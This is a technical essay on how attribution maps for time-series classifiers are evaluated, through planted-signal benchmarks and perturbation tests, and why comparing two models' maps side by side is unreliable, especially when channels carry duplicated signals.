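Researchers test attribution maps in two main ways. They plant a class signal at a known place in synthetic data and check whether the map highlights it, or they corrupt the inputs the map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's output changes. SHAP maps usually beat random maps in both tests and often beat the alternatives. But the scores can be misleading when channels carry the same signal, because a classifier may use only one of the planted copies, and because corrupting one copy leaves the others intact.

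### Planted signals

Precision and recall compare a map with the ground-truth mask, which records where the planted signal is. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map highlights.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues created synthetic datasets that later studies reused. Each recording has 50 channels and 50 time points of random background. Inside a box of cells, they usually added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so every channel in the box carries the same class signal. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and applied ten attribution methods, three of which approximate SHAP. They reported results for the networks with over 95% accuracy.

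The maps often highlighted the time steps that contained the signal, but at those steps they tended to highlight almost every channel, including those that held only noise. Recall across channels was therefore high and precision low. Duplication doesn't explain this error, because the wrongly highlighted channels weren't copies of the signal. They weren't suppressor channels either, since each channel had its own independent noise. No method was clearly better than the others, and the type of network affected the scores more than the method did.

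Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring time steps first, then scoring channels only within the important time steps, and multiplying the two scores. On one dataset, this modestly raised a combined measure of precision and recall for gradient maps, from 0.33 to 0.40.

A team led by Davide Serramazza tested SHAP on three datasets of this kind in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*. Each recording had 20 channels and 100 time points, and the planted shift covered the same ten time points in ten of the channels. The team joined the channels end to end into one long series, trained ROCKET on it and computed SHAP values for 200 segments, ten of which contained the shift. They took absolute values, rescaled each map to run from 0 to 100, and counted a segment as highlighted if it scored above 50. As an alternative, they trained and explained a separate classifier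 for each channel.

The last column of the table, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a planted segment ranks above an unplanted one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Set-up | Classifier accuracy | Precision | Recall | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-periodic | joined channels | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian | joined channels | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Autoregressive | joined channels | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
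| Pseudo-periodic | one classifier per channel | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian | one classifier per channel | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Autoregressive | one classifier per channel | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A linear classifier with a ridge penalty did far better. It classified every test recording correctly, and when the team used its weights as the map, precision and recall were 1.0 on all three datasets except for one score of 0.83. The team concluded that the benchmark is too easy to be a useful test of time-series methods and advised against using it.

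### Should a map highlight every copy?

Another problem with the benchmark is that a map gets full recall only if it highlights all ten planted channels, even though a classifier doesn't need all ten. In the Gaussian data with the default settings, the shift is 1 and the background noise has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the ten shifted points of one channel reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.32, so a classifier that uses only this channel is right 99.9% of the time. A faithful map of that classifier highlights only one of the ten planted segments, which gives it a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1.

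Recall also falls when a model relies unequally on duplicated channels. If a model has weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two copies, as in the earlier example of random starting weights, rescaling turns the smaller value into 43, which is below the threshold of 50. The map then gets a recall of 0.5, even though it shows both weights correctly.

The ridge classifier avoids this because its penalty spreads weight evenly over copies. Its high recall therefore partly reflects how training divided the weight rather than how well a method explains a model. Conditional SHAP would also score higher on such a test, since it gives credit to copies that the model ignores. Maps score well against a ground-truth mask when they are what Chen and colleagues call "true to the data".

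However, this flaw probably explains little of ROCKET's low recall. ROCKET summarises each filter's responses over the whole joined series, so it can hardly rely on one planted channel more than another. Precision was also low on the Gaussian and autoregressive data, so most highlighted segments lay outside the mask, and reliance on a single copy wouldn't cause that. A simpler explanation is that the classifier had learned the signal poorly, since it was right only 72% to 73% of the time on these datasets.

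The Gaussian data suggest that noise in the SHAP estimates also contributed. Using a separate classifier for each channel didn't improve accuracy there, but recall rose from 0.18 to 0.63. Each SHAP computation then covered ten segments instead of 200, which makes the values much easier to estimate. But each classifier also had only one copy and couldn't rely on another instead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

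### A planted signal without copies

A later benchmark avoids the problem because the classifier needs every planted channel. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) uses recordings with eight channels and 500 time points. Two randomly chosen channels each contain a faster wave for 100 time points, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to more than a threshold.

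Each map's score is its average precision, which is high when the planted cells rank at the top. A random map scores 0.052, about the share of cells that are planted. The test compares SHAP, estimated from sampled orderings, with a simple ablation that replaces one cell or segment at a time and records the change in output. The segment results are averages over four settings, from 5 to 20 segments per channel. ConvTran is a transformer, and dResNet is a residual network that receives the channels in several rotated orders.

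| Classifier | Accuracy | SHAP, single cells | SHAP, segments | Ablation, single cells | Ablation, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.967 | 0.194 | 0.457 | 0.370 | 0.464 |
| MiniRocket | 0.929 | 0.088 | 0.477 | 0.186 | 0.465 |
| ResNet | 0.868 | 0.175 | 0.544 | 0.168 | 0.401 |
| dResNet | 0.932 | 0.131 | 0.584 | 0.154 | 0.523 |

Segments more than doubled SHAP's score for every classifier and cut the computing time for dResNet from 53 hours to about seven minutes. With 4,000 single cells, each cell contributes so little that sampling noise easily hides its value. The KernelSHAP estimator scored no better than random on single cells and only 0.13 to 0.23 with segments, so a low score for SHAP can be due to the estimator.

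Even the best maps score far below a perfect 1, but the mask is still stricter than it should be. A classifier can work out a wave's frequency from only some of the 100 time points, and a faithful map of a classifier that does this would leave the rest uncoloured. The points of a long wave are partly redundant, much as duplicated channels are.

Serramazza and colleagues also used the maps to choose channels. They took the full Military Press data, which has 50 channels recording the positions of 25 body parts, and averaged ConvTran's attributions over all recordings and time points to get one number per channel. SHAP and ablation gave the same top eight channels. They then retrained five classifiers on these channels alone and reported the best accuracy from five training runs.

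| Channels used | dResNet | ResNet | ConvTran | MiniRocket | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 by attribution | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.810 | 0.855 |
| 8 chosen by an expert | 0.781 | 0.771 | 0.844 | 0.769 | 0.831 |
| All 50 | 0.504 | 0.615 | 0.831 | 0.805 | 0.823 |

The selection helped the two residual networks greatly and hardly affected ConvTran, the model the attributions came from. This result is useful for anyone who wants a smaller dataset, but it is a weaker test of the maps, because retraining shows what information the chosen channels contain, not what the original model relied on. The top eight channels included the height of the right wrist but not the left. In an exercise that raises both wrists together, a set with the left wrist instead might have done just as well.

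### What a benchmark would have to record

Newer tools still score maps against the known position of the signal. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) is a software package that generates synthetic recordings, saves the mask for each and calculates the usual scores. Users can plant a signal in each channel separately or align signals across channels, so they could create duplicated channels on purpose. *TimeSAE* (2026), a method for explaining time-series models, also scores its maps by precision and recall against known positions.

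Baer states that such tests assume an accurate model probably relies on the planted signal if that signal is the only thing that separates the classes. He warns that this fails if the generator accidentally creates another difference between the classes, such as in overall variance, which the model can use as a shortcut. With duplicated channels, the mask can mark channels the model does not use even when the assumption holds.

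A benchmark for correlated channels would have to measure which channels each trained model relies on. Synthetic data make this possible because the researcher can regenerate a recording with identical background noise but leave the signal out of one channel. Running the model on both versions shows how much its output depends on that channel's copy of the signal. The researcher would have to repeat this for every combination of copies, because a model that computes $x_1$ OR $x_2$ gives the same output when one copy is missing and fails only when both are. A mask with one mark per channel cannot represent "either of these two". Ten copies give 1,023 combinations to remove, which is feasible for a small model.

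If the copies always agreed in the training data, these altered recordings would still be unlike anything in it. An easier solution is to add up the map's values over all copies and compare the total with the rest of the map. This comparison tests whether the map finds the signal, but not whether it assigns the signal to the right channel.

### Corrupting the inputs

Real recordings have no mask, so researchers use perturbation tests instead. To draw a deletion curve, they replace the highest-ranked inputs with neutral or random values, a few at a time, and plot the classifier's output after each step. A good map should make the output fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from a fully corrupted recording and restores the highest-ranked inputs first, so a good map gives a large area.

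AUC Difference combines the two curves. *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022) defines it as the insertion area minus the deletion area, with an ideal value of 1. InterpretTime, which Turbé and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces a growing share of the top-ranked cells with random noise. If $S(X)$ is the class score for the original recording and $S(\bar X)$ the score for the corrupted one, it plots the relative fall

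$$\frac{S(X)-S(\bar X)}{S(X)},$$

and a larger area is better. Papadeas and colleagues point out two differences between the methods. AUC Difference ranks inputs by absolute value and takes its replacements from a recording of the opposite class, while InterpretTime ignores inputs with negative attributions and draws its replacements from a chosen distribution.

SHAP does well in these tests. Serramazza and colleagues applied a modified InterpretTime to three real datasets: accelerometer recordings of jumps, eight channels of Military Press, and 12-lead ECGs. A version of SHAP, either with or without segments, scored highest in all twelve combinations of dataset and classifier. For MiniRocket on the ECGs, for example, SHAP scored 0.80 and a random map scored 0.36.

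A perturbation test has one clear advantage over a mask when channels are duplicated. If the model uses only channel 1, corrupting channel 1 changes the output but corrupting its copy does not, so a map that credits only channel 1 scores better. The test becomes unreliable when the model can use another copy in place of the corrupted one.

### Why removing one copy may change nothing

Take the four spike-detecting models again, with the input $(1,1)$. Let zero be both SHAP's reference and the test's replacement value, so that every map is exactly right for the model it explains. For the OR model, the map gives each channel 1/2, and the test proceeds as follows:

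1. The test sets one of the two top-ranked channels, say channel 1, to 0.
2. Channel 2 still contains the spike, so the output stays at 1.
3. The test sets channel 2 to 0 as well, and only now does the output fall to 0.

The areas in the table assume straight lines between the outputs and a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | SHAP map | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area | AUC Difference |
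|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| average | (1/2, 1/2) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last three models have identical and correct maps, but their deletion areas range from 0.25 to 0.75. Someone comparing these areas would think the AND model had a much better map than the OR model. AUC Difference is 0 for all three, the same as the average for a random ranking. The scores therefore depend on both the quality of the map and how the model combines its copies.

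A correct map can even lose to a wrong one if the test stops early. Add a third channel with an independent, weaker signal:

$$f=0.8\,(x_1\text{ OR }x_2)+0.2\,x_3 .$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$, SHAP gives channels 1, 2 and 3 the values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Deleting the channels in that order produces the outputs 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. A map that wrongly ranks channel 3 first, then 1 and 2, produces 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0. The wrong map looks better after one deletion, but the correct map does better after two and over the full curve. In this example, running the test to the end is therefore safer than looking at only the first few deletions.

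Ismail and colleagues recognised part of the problem in 2020, writing that when accuracy stays the same after a deletion, either the map is wrong or the deletion was not enough to make the model fail. Meng, Wagner and Triguero (2023), in *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation*, give a similar example with a model that outputs 1 only if all three inputs are 1. For the input $(0,0,1)$, changing either zero alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both turns it to 1. They therefore search for the smallest set of inputs that changes the prediction when replaced together. For the OR model, that set would correctly contain both copies.

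Their method also replaces inputs with realistic values, which a generative model produces from the rest of the recording. This avoids giving the classifier impossible recordings, but the test fails when channels are exact copies. If the test removes the spike from channel 1, the generative model restores it from channel 2. The output then stays at 1 for all four models, including $x_1$ and the AND model, which depend completely on channel 1. Conditional SHAP fails to distinguish the four models for the same reason.

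Some tests measure the damage to other classifiers instead of the one being explained. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* used such a test, called AMEE, with three classifiers as referees. On the jump data, SHAP scored 1.00 and a random map 0.99, while on Military Press the scores were 1.00 and 0.07. When channels are duplicated, the referees may use a different copy from the classifier being explained. Corrupting that classifier's copy could then leave the referees unaffected, giving a faithful map a poor score.

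### How much depends on the replacement values?

The result of a perturbation test also depends on what replaces the deleted values. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) compared 16 kinds of replacement on three single-channel datasets. On FordA, a set of engine sensor recordings, simple gradient maps changed the most predictions when very low values replaced whole stretches of the signal. With zeros as the replacement, a method that blanks out parts of the input did best.

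Serramazza and colleagues found the same instability with several channels. The table shows InterpretTime scores for ConvTran on Military Press with three kinds of random noise, each with a different winner. Permutation here means swapping in values from other recordings.

| Replacement noise | SHAP | Ablation | Permutation | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.871 | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.522 |
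| Matched to each channel and time point | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.654 | 0.289 |
| Matched to the whole dataset | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.633 | 0.565 |

On the researchers' synthetic data, InterpretTime's standard noise made the test almost useless. As the corruption grew, all four classifiers assigned every recording to the same class, and SHAP scored 0.448 on ConvTran, against 0.444 for a random map. To address this, the researchers try six kinds of replacement, drop those for which the attribution methods don't beat a random map by at least 15%, and average the rest. This makes the rankings less dependent on a single choice of replacement, but it also assumes that the methods are better than random, which is part of what the test is meant to check.

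Turbé and colleagues added noise to the training data so that corrupted recordings would be more familiar to the classifier. Serramazza and colleagues object that this rules out testing classifiers that are already trained. Adding noise may also change how a classifier uses duplicated channels. If any channel can be corrupted during training, using every copy helps the classifier, and we can then learn little from its map about a classifier trained without the noise.

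### When one class supplies the whole score

An average score can hide the fact that a test works for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, examined this on four single-channel datasets with two networks and five attribution methods. They corrupted each recording twice, once starting from the highest-ranked time points and once from the lowest, and measured the average gap between the two output curves. This degradation score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the highly ranked points mattered more.

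On FordB, another set of engine recordings, the better methods got clearly positive scores for many recordings of one class, but scores for the other class stayed close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate the replacement values with a particular class. If a network tends to classify flat signals as class 0, flattening part of a class 0 recording won't weaken its prediction, however good the map is. This is plausible because, in an experiment by Le Nguyen and Ifrim, ROCKET usually assigned all-zero series to one class with high confidence.

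To expose the effect, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty for the difference between the classes. With two classes and the penalty at full strength, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\tfrac12\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\bigr| ,$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{DS}}$ is the average over all recordings and the other two terms are the averages for each class. For GradientShap on FordA, with zeros as replacements and a network called InceptionTime, the score fell from 0.149 to 0.000. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.30 and the other about zero. Replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

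They recommend reporting results for each class, applying the penalty, and using several replacements that push predictions towards different classes. Reporting by class is the most informative, because the penalty treats every difference between classes as a defect, even though maps may be better for some classes. None of the three remedies helps with duplicated channels. If a deletion curve stays flat, the map may be wrong, the replacement may resemble the predicted class, or the model may be using a copy that the test has not yet removed.

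### Do the two kinds of test agree?

The same team compared masks and perturbation tests in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025). They generated eight single-channel datasets with a pulse, wave, trend or shift in level at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. On seven datasets, the maps matched the mask better for the class with the taller or longer pattern. The degradation score favoured the other class on six. For individual recordings, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

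With the level shifts, redundancy can contribute to low scores even within one channel. Baer and colleagues suggest that the maps concentrated on the edges, where the level changes, while the mask covered the whole raised stretch. Much of that stretch repeats the same information, so a network that detects the edges can ignore the middle. A faithful map then gets low recall, and deleting single points has little effect on the network's output. The experiment covered gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion but not SHAP, so it is stronger evidence about the tests than about SHAP maps.

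Both kinds of test show the same large differences between methods. In the benchmark where the class depends on two frequencies, Serramazza and colleagues found that both ranked KernelSHAP below sampled SHAP, ablation and permutation for all four classifiers when segments were used, and ranked a random map last. The rankings differed mainly in the order of methods with similar scores.

With duplicated channels, the deletion and recall tests can disagree even when both work correctly. Suppose a researcher plants the same signal in two channels and the trained model simply outputs $x_1$, the value of channel 1. Interventional SHAP credits only channel 1, which gives the best possible deletion area, 0.25, but a recall of one half. Conditional SHAP credits both channels equally and gets full recall. Its deletion area is 0.25 if the test happens to remove channel 1 first and 0.75 if it removes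 channel 2 first.

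## Can maps placed side by side show that one model learned more than another?

Two models' maps of the same recording can't show by themselves that one model learned more, although papers on time-series classifiers often conclude this when one map has cleaner or more plausible colours. Maps can differ for many reasons unrelated to learning, and models that have learned very different amounts can have maps that look the same. A fair comparison needs many recordings and several training runs of each model. Even then, it shows how the models differ in what they rely on, not how much they learned.

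### What else can differ between two overlays

*INSHAPE* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2026) includes a typical figure of this kind. Its classifier selects a few stretches of each time series and bases its prediction on them. The figure marks these stretches on one series, next to the patterns that two earlier methods match to the same series. The earlier patterns overlap and fit the signal loosely, and Lee and colleagues conclude that their own are easier to interpret. But their method starts by cutting the series into pieces that don't overlap, so its highlights would look tidy even if it had selected the wrong pieces. The classifier's design is better evidence than the figure, because it sets everything outside the selected stretches to zero, so the prediction can depend only on those stretches and where they lie.

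With SHAP overlays, at least seven things can differ apart from what the models learned:

| What differs | How it changes the picture |
|---|---|
| Example | Two models' maps can match on one recording and not on the next |
| Colour scale | Rescaling each map to its own maximum hides differences in size |
| Output | Maps of a raw score and of a probability have different units |
| Background | The values explain a change from a different starting point |
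| Explainer | Different methods compute different quantities |
| Seed | Retraining the same model can move the colours |
| Split among copies | Models with equal predictions can divide credit differently between duplicated channels |

How different two maps look can depend on the colour scale. Suppose that three channels have SHAP values of 2, 1 and 0.5 in model A and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 in model B, measured in log odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$). If both models start from a probability of 0.5, these values raise it to 0.97 in A and 0.67 in B. When the software rescales each map to its own maximum, both become (1, 0.5, 0.25) and the overlays are identical. On a shared scale, B's strongest colour is a fifth as strong as A's, and its overlay looks almost empty.

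The shared scale is more accurate, but it can also mislead. If B's log odds are a fifth of A's on every recording, the two models always choose the same class and are equally accurate. B's map is paler only because its probabilities are less extreme. By the efficiency property, SHAP values sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so a model whose probabilities are too extreme gets more colour than one whose probabilities are realistic.

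The comparison also depends on whether the SHAP values explain log odds or probabilities. Suppose each of two channels adds 4 to model A's log odds and 1 to model B's, starting from 0. In log odds, A's values are four times as large as B's. In probabilities, A rises from 0.5 to 0.98 with one channel and almost to 1 with both, so each channel gets a SHAP value of 0.25. B rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and then 0.88, so each channel gets 0.19. A's values are then only 1.3 times as large as B's, because a probability can't go above 1.

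Maps from different models can also look alike because they are computed from the same signal. With a linear model and an all-zero reference, each SHAP value is a weight multiplied by the signal at that point, so the tallest peaks tend to get the strongest colours even when the weights are random. An ECG map may therefore highlight the large spike in each heartbeat whether or not the model learned anything from it.

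### Wrists first or hips first?

A difference between maps is hard to interpret when both the classifier and the explanation method change, as they do in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, which applied SHAP to ROCKET and dCAM to dResNet on eight channels of the Military Press data. dCAM works only on networks that average their features over time just before the output. It feeds the network the channels in many random orders and assigns credit according to how the network's internal activations change with a channel's position. The two classifiers had similar accuracy, 83% for ROCKET and 79% for dResNet.

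The researchers averaged each method's maps over all recordings and time points and rescaled the results so that the top channel had a value of 1. For comparison, they trained a separate ROCKET classifier on each channel.

| Channel | Accuracy, this channel alone | SHAP on ROCKET | dCAM on dResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left elbow | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Right elbow | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Right wrist | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
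| Left wrist | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Left shoulder | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Right shoulder | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Left hip | 0.39 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Right hip | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

SHAP ranked the wrists and elbows highest, while dCAM ranked the hips highest. The rank correlation between each method's ranking and the single-channel accuracies is 0.79 for SHAP and −0.38 for dCAM. Experts on the exercise also consider the elbows and wrists most important and the hips least.

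This comparison doesn't show that ROCKET had learned the exercise and dResNet had not, because the model and the explainer changed together. The hips could be at the top because dResNet relied on them or because dCAM was inaccurate. Running SHAP on dResNet would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers didn't do this because their SHAP library accepted only one-dimensional series. Serramazza and colleagues later applied SHAP to dResNet, but the channel ranking they published came from ConvTran.

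The single-channel accuracies don't settle the question either, because they measure only how informative each channel is by itself. The best channel reaches only 0.60, compared with 0.83 for all eight together. A hip channel that is weak alone could still help in combination with others, as a suppressor channel does, so dCAM's ranking might describe dResNet correctly.

The colour scale would have a large effect here. The SHAP values run only from 0.76 to 1.00, so on a scale that starts at zero, the hips are coloured about three quarters as strongly as the wrists. If the software instead stretches the colours from the lowest value to the highest, the hips appear blank.

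The choice of recording would also affect the comparison. For one normal press that both models classified correctly, SHAP and dCAM emphasised similar channels, although dCAM marked shorter stretches. For one asymmetrical press, SHAP highlighted the wrists and elbows, while dCAM highlighted the hips. A paper with only one figure could have shown either agreement or disagreement.

### Three maps of one ECG

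*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that produces its own attribution map. For each ECG, the network computes a weight for every lead and time point and multiplies it by the signal there. These products form the map, and their sum plus a constant is the network's score. One version has a single score for infarction (a heart attack) against a normal ECG, and the other has a separate score for each class.

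One of their figures shows both versions' maps of the same ECG below a map from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal features by their gradients. The table gives each model's output for that ECG and each model's ROC-AUC for separating infarction from normal ECGs across the test set.

| Map | Probability of infarction | Log odds | ROC-AUC, all test ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.556 | 0.22 | 0.970 |
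| ECG-IMN, single score | 0.945 | 2.84 | 0.963 |
| ECG-IMN, score per class | 0.741 | 1.05 | 0.959 |

On this ECG, the ordinary network was close to undecided and the single-score network was nearly certain. Over the whole test set, the ordinary network was slightly better than the other two networks. Someone who judged the models by this example would probably rank them in the wrong order.

The maps also explain different quantities. In the single-score version, a positive product is evidence for infarction and against a normal ECG. In the two-score version, the map covers only the infarction score, but the probability depends on the difference between the two scores. A stretch of signal that adds 2 to both scores would look important in this map but leave the probability unchanged.

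The figure shows only three of the twelve leads "for visual clarity", so readers can't see how the models divide credit among the six limb leads. Thambawita and colleagues describe their maps as "faithful by design", and the products do add up to the score. But because the limb leads overlap, the division of credit among them can still be arbitrary.

Thambawita and colleagues use the figure to compare different amounts of smoothing, not to rank the models. They add up the products within time windows of a chosen length, so values of opposite sign inside a window cancel. They acknowledge that the maps are sensitive to this length, so two maps of the same model can also look different if their window lengths differ.

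### Five networks and five time windows

Similar maps need to be interpreted as carefully as different ones. In *Anticipation Before Action*, Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues (2026) recorded EEG from 28 people wearing a mixed-reality headset as they looked at an icon either to select it or just to observe it. Five networks used the EEG to distinguish the two cases. Chiossi and colleagues used LIME to produce the maps and averaged them over correctly classified trials.

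| Network | Accuracy | Electrodes with the highest importance | Time window of the scalp map (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGInceptionERP | 78.4% | PO7, PO8 and others in a ring | 872–1,772 |
| EEGResNet | 75.8% | CPz, Pz, POz | 512–1,412 |
| ShallowFBCSPNet | 74.2% | CP1–CP4, P1–P4 and neighbours | 1,872–2,772 |
| EEGNetv4 | 73.6% | Pz, CPz, Cz | 1,064–1,964 |
| Deep4Net | 73.2% | Pz, CPz, P3–P6 | 1,504–2,404 |

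All the maps were strongest towards the back of the head, and Chiossi and colleagues conclude that the networks "converged on similar anticipatory neural features". But the software chose a different time window for each network, based on when that network's importance values peaked. The window for ShallowFBCSPNet starts 460 milliseconds after the one for EEGResNet ends. Similar scalp maps from different moments are weak evidence that two networks detected the same brain response. A difference in peak electrodes is also weak evidence that the responses were different, because neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal.

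Chiossi and colleagues write that the networks received 750 milliseconds of EEG per trial, but each window in the maps lasts 900 milliseconds, so it is unclear which part of the recording the maps cover. The paper's concentration scores don't help much in comparing the maps, since the broadest and the most sharply localised both score between 0.98 and 0.99. If the score is ordinary normalised entropy, a value near 1 would mean that importance was spread almost evenly.

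Accuracy is better evidence than the maps of which network learned more, but the ranking depends on the test. The accuracies in the table are for networks trained on each person's own data. When the researchers tested on people who were not in the training data, Deep4Net did best with 69.2%, and EEGInceptionERP reached only 63.1%. The maps gave no sign of this change in order. The new order may not be reliable, though, because the test set held 10% of the participants, or about three people.

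### Does using the same explainer solve the problem?

In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) applied the same three attribution methods to three kinds of network. They placed each single-channel recording early, in the middle or late in a larger four-channel table of random noise, so that the recording filled 15% of the table. They checked whether a map ranked the recording's time points in the same order wherever the recording was placed, and how many of the recording's cells ranked near the top.

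These results are from feature ablation on one of five datasets, which covers electricity demand. Consistency is 1 if the order never changes and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Network | Consistency | Share of the recording's cells found |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.87 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| TCN (convolutional) | 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| Transformer | −0.05 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

The LSTM's maps were by far the steadiest, but they highlighted almost none of the recording. Balestra and colleagues explain that the maps concentrated on the last time steps, regardless of what was there. The transformer's maps highlighted most of the recording but ranked its points differently each time. Which network looks better therefore depends on whether the reader values stable maps or maps that highlight the right place. The paper doesn't give the networks' accuracies, so we can't tell whether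 either impression matches what the networks learned.

Using the same explainer for every model is still necessary, because it removes one of the seven differences. Even then, the type of network can considerably change how a map looks.

### How well do people judge maps by eye?

Researchers have often relied on visual judgement. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a way of explaining models. A third of them gave only examples as support for the method, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the method on people. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers. The share that relied only on examples fell over the period.

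Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing a plausible map with a correct one. A strange map can mean that the model relies on something strange or that the explanation is wrong, and looking at the map doesn't reveal which. This affects comparisons between models, because a model that relies on an artefact gets a strange map from a good explainer but may get a plausible one from a poor explainer.

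In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested how much maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Their second test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which teach it nothing useful about the classes.

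*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. For an image of a handwritten zero, most methods produced very similar maps for the network trained on correct labels and the one trained on random labels. In some cases, a similarity score detected a difference that people could hardly see. This is close to a direct test of whether side-by-side maps can show that one model learned more than another, since only one of these networks had learned to recognise digits.

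*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the images. A likely reason is that a digit on an empty background leaves little else to highlight. In new tests, each image contained several objects, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had done poorly in the original tests, highlighted the correct object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of an untrained network. The original failures may therefore be weaker evidence against the methods than people assumed. They are still a reason for caution when judging maps by eye, because many recordings also have one prominent event that any map will highlight.

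Randomising a model's weights changes its outputs and therefore its exact SHAP values, but the change may be hard to see if the same tall peaks dominate both maps.

People also struggle when explanations conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought raw values from different methods could not be compared directly, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, on different types of model.

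In one study, researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Both explanations in each pair were of the same model, so the study doesn't measure how well people compare two models. It does show that changing the explanation method can produce the kinds of differences that readers might attribute to the models.

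Agreement between maps doesn't prove learning either, because the model's training may have encouraged it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explainers disagree.

More user studies wouldn't automatically solve this. Nauta and colleagues cite the concern that people favour simple explanations close to what they expect, which disadvantages methods that follow the network more closely. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes.

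### What pictures are good for

Maps are a quick way to find things worth testing. If all the colour lies on the last few time steps, as with the LSTM, or there is strong colour on a disconnected electrode or on the zeros that pad a short recording, something may be wrong, and one such map is enough to justify an experiment.

Pictures also show details that averages lose. On the jump data in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification*, SHAP and dCAM ranked the three accelerometer axes in the same order, with the y axis first. But in the overlays of one jump, SHAP highlighted a small peak on that axis around time step 200, while dCAM highlighted the start of the taller peak after it. In another jump, dCAM highlighted the x axis more, although x came last in its average ranking.

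If a model ignores a channel, the channel's exact interventional SHAP values are always zero, so a single map with an exact nonzero value for that channel shows that the model uses it. Estimating how much more one model relies on the channel than another takes many maps.

### How to compare two models fairly

A fair comparison keeps everything the same except the models, and measures how much the maps change when someone merely retrains a model:

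1. Choose the measure in advance, such as the share of attribution that goes to a particular group of channels.
2. Choose the recordings before looking at any maps, for example 200 at random from the test set, including some that the models get wrong.
3. Use the same explainer, output, background and segments for both models, with enough samples to keep estimation noise small. Draw all the maps on one colour scale.
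4. Train each model several times with different seeds and compute maps for every run.
5. Compare the difference between the models with the differences between runs of the same model.

The measure needs some thought when channels carry the same signal. One option from Krishna and colleagues is feature agreement, the fraction of the top $k$ features that two maps share:

$$\frac{|T_A\cap T_B|}{k},$$

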